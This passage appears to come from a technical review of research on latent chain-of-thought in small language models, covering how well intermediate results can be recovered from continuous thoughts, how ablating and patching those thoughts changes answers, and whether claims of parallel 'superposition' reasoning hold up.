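| Model and method | Accuracy with thoughts | Gain over a separate model trained to answer directly | Gain over direct answers from the same three-way model |
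|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 33.1% | 16.3 points | −0.3 points |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.2% | 25.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 35.7% | 5.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 56.0% | 25.9 points | −2.4 points |

The first two columns come from models trained for one mode each. Within a three-way model, most of the gain over direct answering disappears. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues devised this comparison in 2025. For CODI in Llama 3.2 1B, they found a gain of about 5 points, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a small loss. Either way, most of CODI's advantage over direct answering seems to come from learning from written solutions. Written steps still beat continuous thoughts in all four three-way models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

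These results are compatible with the early-stopping test. A model that has always been trained with six thoughts may rely on them, whereas one trained to answer directly can learn to do similar work within its layers. It may still use the thoughts when they are available.

### Recovering the working from the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each latent thought on mathematics problems and kept the ten most probable tokens. They then searched these tokens backwards for a known correct solution. For Carmen's problem, they would start from the answer, 70, look for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then for the numbers that produce those. They counted a solution as found only if every step appeared in a possible order.

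In GPT-2 trained with Coconut, Carmen's solution is easy to follow. The numbers 3 and 10 rank just below the top at one position, and 30 ranks first at the next. Later, 5 and 8 also rank just below the top, right before 40 appears.

The search found the standard solution for 54 per cent of the problems this model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65 per cent, and letting the search take starting numbers from the question raised it to 93 per cent. The other three models mostly represented results without the numbers that produced them. The search found a complete solution for 65 to 71 per cent of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, and for only 8 to 17 per cent when it could not.

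When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24 to 36 per cent of cases. In those cases, the models represented an incorrect solution more strongly. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases.

The higher figures somewhat overstate how much the thoughts contain. In a one-step problem, the starting numbers are in the question and the result is the answer, so a correct reply counts as a success even if the thoughts contain nothing. The control doesn't correct for this, because a solution to another problem usually involves different numbers and ends in a different answer. A control that used wrong solutions built from the same question's numbers would be a harder test.

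Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the model's calculations without knowing the solution. They took the most probable whole number at each thought, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each one by editing the question. If 30 appears at a thought because the model multiplied 10 by 3, changing the 10 in the question to 12 should change the 30 to 36. They made three such edits for each step, using 460 problems in which every number was different and took up a single token.

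For GPT-2 with Coconut, this produced a complete solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when only one edit per step had to succeed, and for 67 per cent when all three did. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower, so a missing step could be a sign that the answer is unreliable. Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower in Llama than in GPT-2, while CODI's was similar in both.

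This is better evidence than a single reading because the number in the thought changes as the calculation requires, but it does not show that the answer depends on that number, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They add that the thoughts may be readable only because both methods train on written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning in pretraining might represent its steps in a form that cannot be decoded with the output matrix.

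### Which thought holds which result

According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.2 1B trained with CODI uses the intermediate results in its latent thoughts to solve three-step problems. The third thought held the first result and the fifth held the second, and activation patching confirmed that the model needed both. In a problem like Carmen's, the third thought would hold 30 and the fifth would hold 40. The last result, 70, is the answer.

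Other researchers had reported that CODI's thoughts in GPT-2 alternate between locating the numbers and doing the calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in that model but not in the Coconut models. In Llama with CODI, some thoughts held results and others did not, but they did not clearly alternate. Intermediate results are common to these models, but their positions depend on the model and the training method.

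Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, found another difference between the two methods by measuring how far the hidden state moves from each thought to the next. For thoughts z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, they calculated

λ(t) = log(‖z(t + 1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖)

A positive value means the latest move was larger than the one before. In GPT-2, CODI's moves shrank throughout, while Coconut's grew sharply around the middle of the sequence. The researchers interpret this growth as exploration of several candidate paths, but it might also occur when a model starts a new calculation. They acknowledge that linking these movements to reasoning would take further causal tests.

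### Removing and replacing thoughts in larger models

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found that a linear map could predict the hidden states of written steps fairly well from the latent thoughts. This is limited evidence that the thoughts encode those steps, because both sets of hidden states come from the same question and the map may partly rely on information about that question.

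Their interventions are more informative. The paper does not name the model behind these figures.

| Change to the thoughts | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards one from a similar solved problem | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early thought to make the correct answer more probable | 24.1% |
| Replace them all with thoughts from another question | 2.5% |
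| Replace written steps with those from another question | 95.0% |

Removing all the latent thoughts left about nine in ten answers unchanged, although Chang and colleagues conclude that early thoughts are critical to the answer. Removing the thoughts changed more answers than replacing them with thoughts about a different problem. The missing positions may therefore have affected the answers as much as the missing content did.

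They also argue that replacing the thoughts transfers a plan from one question to another, because the effect went toward the other question's answer 48.3 per cent of the time. If this means that the other answer became more probable in 48.3 per cent of cases, it is about what we would expect by chance.

The targeted edits show that thoughts can affect the answer, but not how much the thoughts normally contribute, since the researchers chose one of the edits because it would favour the correct answer. Several such edits raised accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions by 0.4 to 1.8 points. However, for Qwen3-8B with Coconut, the validation scores used to choose the settings are identical to the reported test scores, so the researchers may have tuned the edits on the test questions.

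Larger models may depend less on the thoughts, but the two available tests differ too much to establish a trend. In the GPT-2 that Aswal and colleagues tested, removing CODI's thoughts lowered accuracy on mathematics by 16 points. Here, removal changed 11 per cent of answers, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Longer chains in a small CODI model

In school mathematics, a problem often has several valid solutions, and no single thought has to contain a particular number. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* uses a stricter task, in which the model starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies by the next number and adds 1. Results wrap round at 50. With the inputs 7, 4 and 3, the model has to calculate

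7 × 4 + 1 = 29
29 × 3 + 1 = 88, which wraps to 38

This is a two-hop problem, with 29 as its intermediate result. The main model has three layers and produces six thoughts. It almost certainly started from random weights, though the paper doesn't explicitly say so. The paper describes small GPT-2-style models trained on artificial tasks, and even the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released has 12 layers.

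On two-hop problems, the researchers could read the intermediate result with the logit lens at all six thoughts. To test whether the model used this result, they paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, and moved hidden states from one problem to the other. Moving the state at the first thought changed the model's answer to that of the other problem in 80.1 per cent of cases, compared with 71.5 per cent at the second thought and 0.5 per cent at the fifth.

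Changing the fifth thought has little effect, even though the result is still readable there, because the model takes the result mainly from earlier thoughts. When the answer position could attend to only one thought, the model kept 97 per cent of its accuracy with the second but only 28 per cent with the sixth.

The same swap had its largest effect, 90.1 per cent, at the marker that opens the latent reasoning, before the model had produced any thoughts. The model has apparently computed 29 by the time it finishes reading the question. On these short problems, its thoughts mostly store the result and pass it on. The last input, 3, reaches the answer position directly by a separate path, and the model combines it with 29 there.

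With three hops, most runs showed both intermediate results in order, the first in the early thoughts and the second near the end. With four or more hops, the researchers could usually read only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. In a seven-hop problem, for example, the thoughts might show the fifth and sixth results but not the first four. The same pattern held even at 31 hops.

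The model can get away with this partial shortcut because many steps discard information. Suppose the next input is 10. The new result is then 10 times the old one plus 1, wrapped at 50, so the old results 4, 9, 14 and so on all give 41. The model needs only the old result's remainder after division by 5. In general, if results wrap at m and the next input is x, the number of old results that lead to the same new one is

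d = greatest common divisor of x and m

A step discards nothing when d is 1. If m is prime, such as 41, d is 1 at every step, so an early input keeps its full influence on the answer. In the table, accuracy covers problems of all lengths up to 32 inputs, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Results wrap at | Inputs that discard information | Written steps | Direct answer | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
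| 41 | 0% | 100.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| 46 | 51% | 93.6% | 5.9% | 16.7% |
| 49 | 13% | 100.0% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 59% | 100.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% |
| 48 | 66% | 100.0% | 45.6% | 91.1% |

CODI does best when most steps discard information and barely beats answering directly when none do. When results wrap at 46, many steps discard information, but nearly all of those merge only two results into one. When results wrap at 41, even the last intermediate result can no longer be read from the latent thoughts on long chains.

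The researchers also found this effect outside multiplication, in a task that used eight lookup tables. They controlled how many of the tables gave every input a different output. On five-step problems, the model showed all the intermediate results when every table gave some inputs the same output. It showed only the late results with a mixture of the two kinds of table, and no clear sequence when every table gave each input a different output.

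The researchers also removed parts of the training to see which mattered on 31-hop problems. The late results were still readable without the distance term, but they disappeared when the researchers removed the teacher loss as well. Practice at writing the steps therefore seems to matter more than matching the hidden state before the answer, the part CODI is named for.

On long chains, this small model skips most of the steps, while fine-tuned models solving short mathematics problems often represent every result. These findings don't fit a simple division in which models trained from scratch use their thoughts and fine-tuned models ignore them.

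### A claim of superposition in fine-tuned models

All these readings concern successive steps of one calculation, but Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* that a fine-tuned model can follow several solutions at once. Like Soft Thinking, their Latent-SFT method represents each thought as a weighted mixture of word embeddings, but it trains the model to produce and use the mixtures.

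First, an encoder, which starts as a copy of the model, reads a written solution cut into short pieces, for example two tokens each. After each piece, it summarises the solution so far as a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and these probabilities are the weights of the mixture. The encoder is trained to include enough information for the model to reconstruct the rest of the solution. The model then learns to predict the same probabilities from the question and its own earlier thoughts, without seeing the written solution.

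With Latent-SFT, Llama 3.2 1B scored 52.4 per cent on school mathematics using about 13 thoughts, while with written steps it scored 49.4 per cent using 70 tokens. Deng and colleagues also report 13.3 per cent for CODI. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 56.0 per cent from CODI with the same base model and 59.4 per cent from written steps, so Latent-SFT's lead may reflect weak baselines. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.2 per cent with Latent-SFT and 17.7 per cent with written steps. The written solutions averaged 4,016 tokens under a limit of about 4,000, so the model probably reached the limit before finishing many problems.

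The claim of superposition rests on two measures. The first, the effective compression ratio, measures how much of the written solution appears among the most probable words at the matching thoughts. A score above 1 means that a thought covers more than one written token on average. Nearly all problems scored above 1, and doubling the length of the pieces nearly doubled the score. This shows that the thoughts compress a solution, as they were trained to do. But the test is lenient, because the researchers checked up to the 300 most probable words and these solutions consist mainly of numbers and arithmetic signs.

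The second measure, the effective number of chains, concerns parallel search. For each problem, Deng and colleagues constructed several alternative solutions and measured how evenly the thoughts' probabilities supported them. A low score means one solution has most of the support. The average was about three to four, and most problems scored above 1.7, the researchers' threshold for significant parallelism.

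Alternative solutions to one problem tend to share numbers, which could raise this score without any parallel search. For example, Carmen's total is the same whether we calculate the crosswords or the sudokus first. Both solutions contain 30, 40 and 70, so a model that follows one also gives some support to the other.

Training could also produce the spread by averaging over different solutions, since an uncertain model does best by dividing its probability among the options, as on ProsQA. If half of the training solutions to problems like Carmen's begin with 30 and half with 40, the model would learn to split its probability between the two numbers, even if it later used only one of them.

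The method also adds Gumbel noise to the targets, which spreads them further. If the encoder gives one word a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the noisy targets average about 82 and 18 per cent. Some of the measured parallelism may therefore come from the noise.

Neither measure tests whether the answer depends on more than one solution. A useful control would calculate the effective number of chains for a model that writes out its steps, using the probabilities at each token before one is chosen. That model commits to a single solution as it writes, so if it also scored three or four, the measure would be detecting uncertainty and shared numbers. A stronger test would remove from the thoughts only the numbers that belong to one solution and check whether the model could still reach the answer by another.
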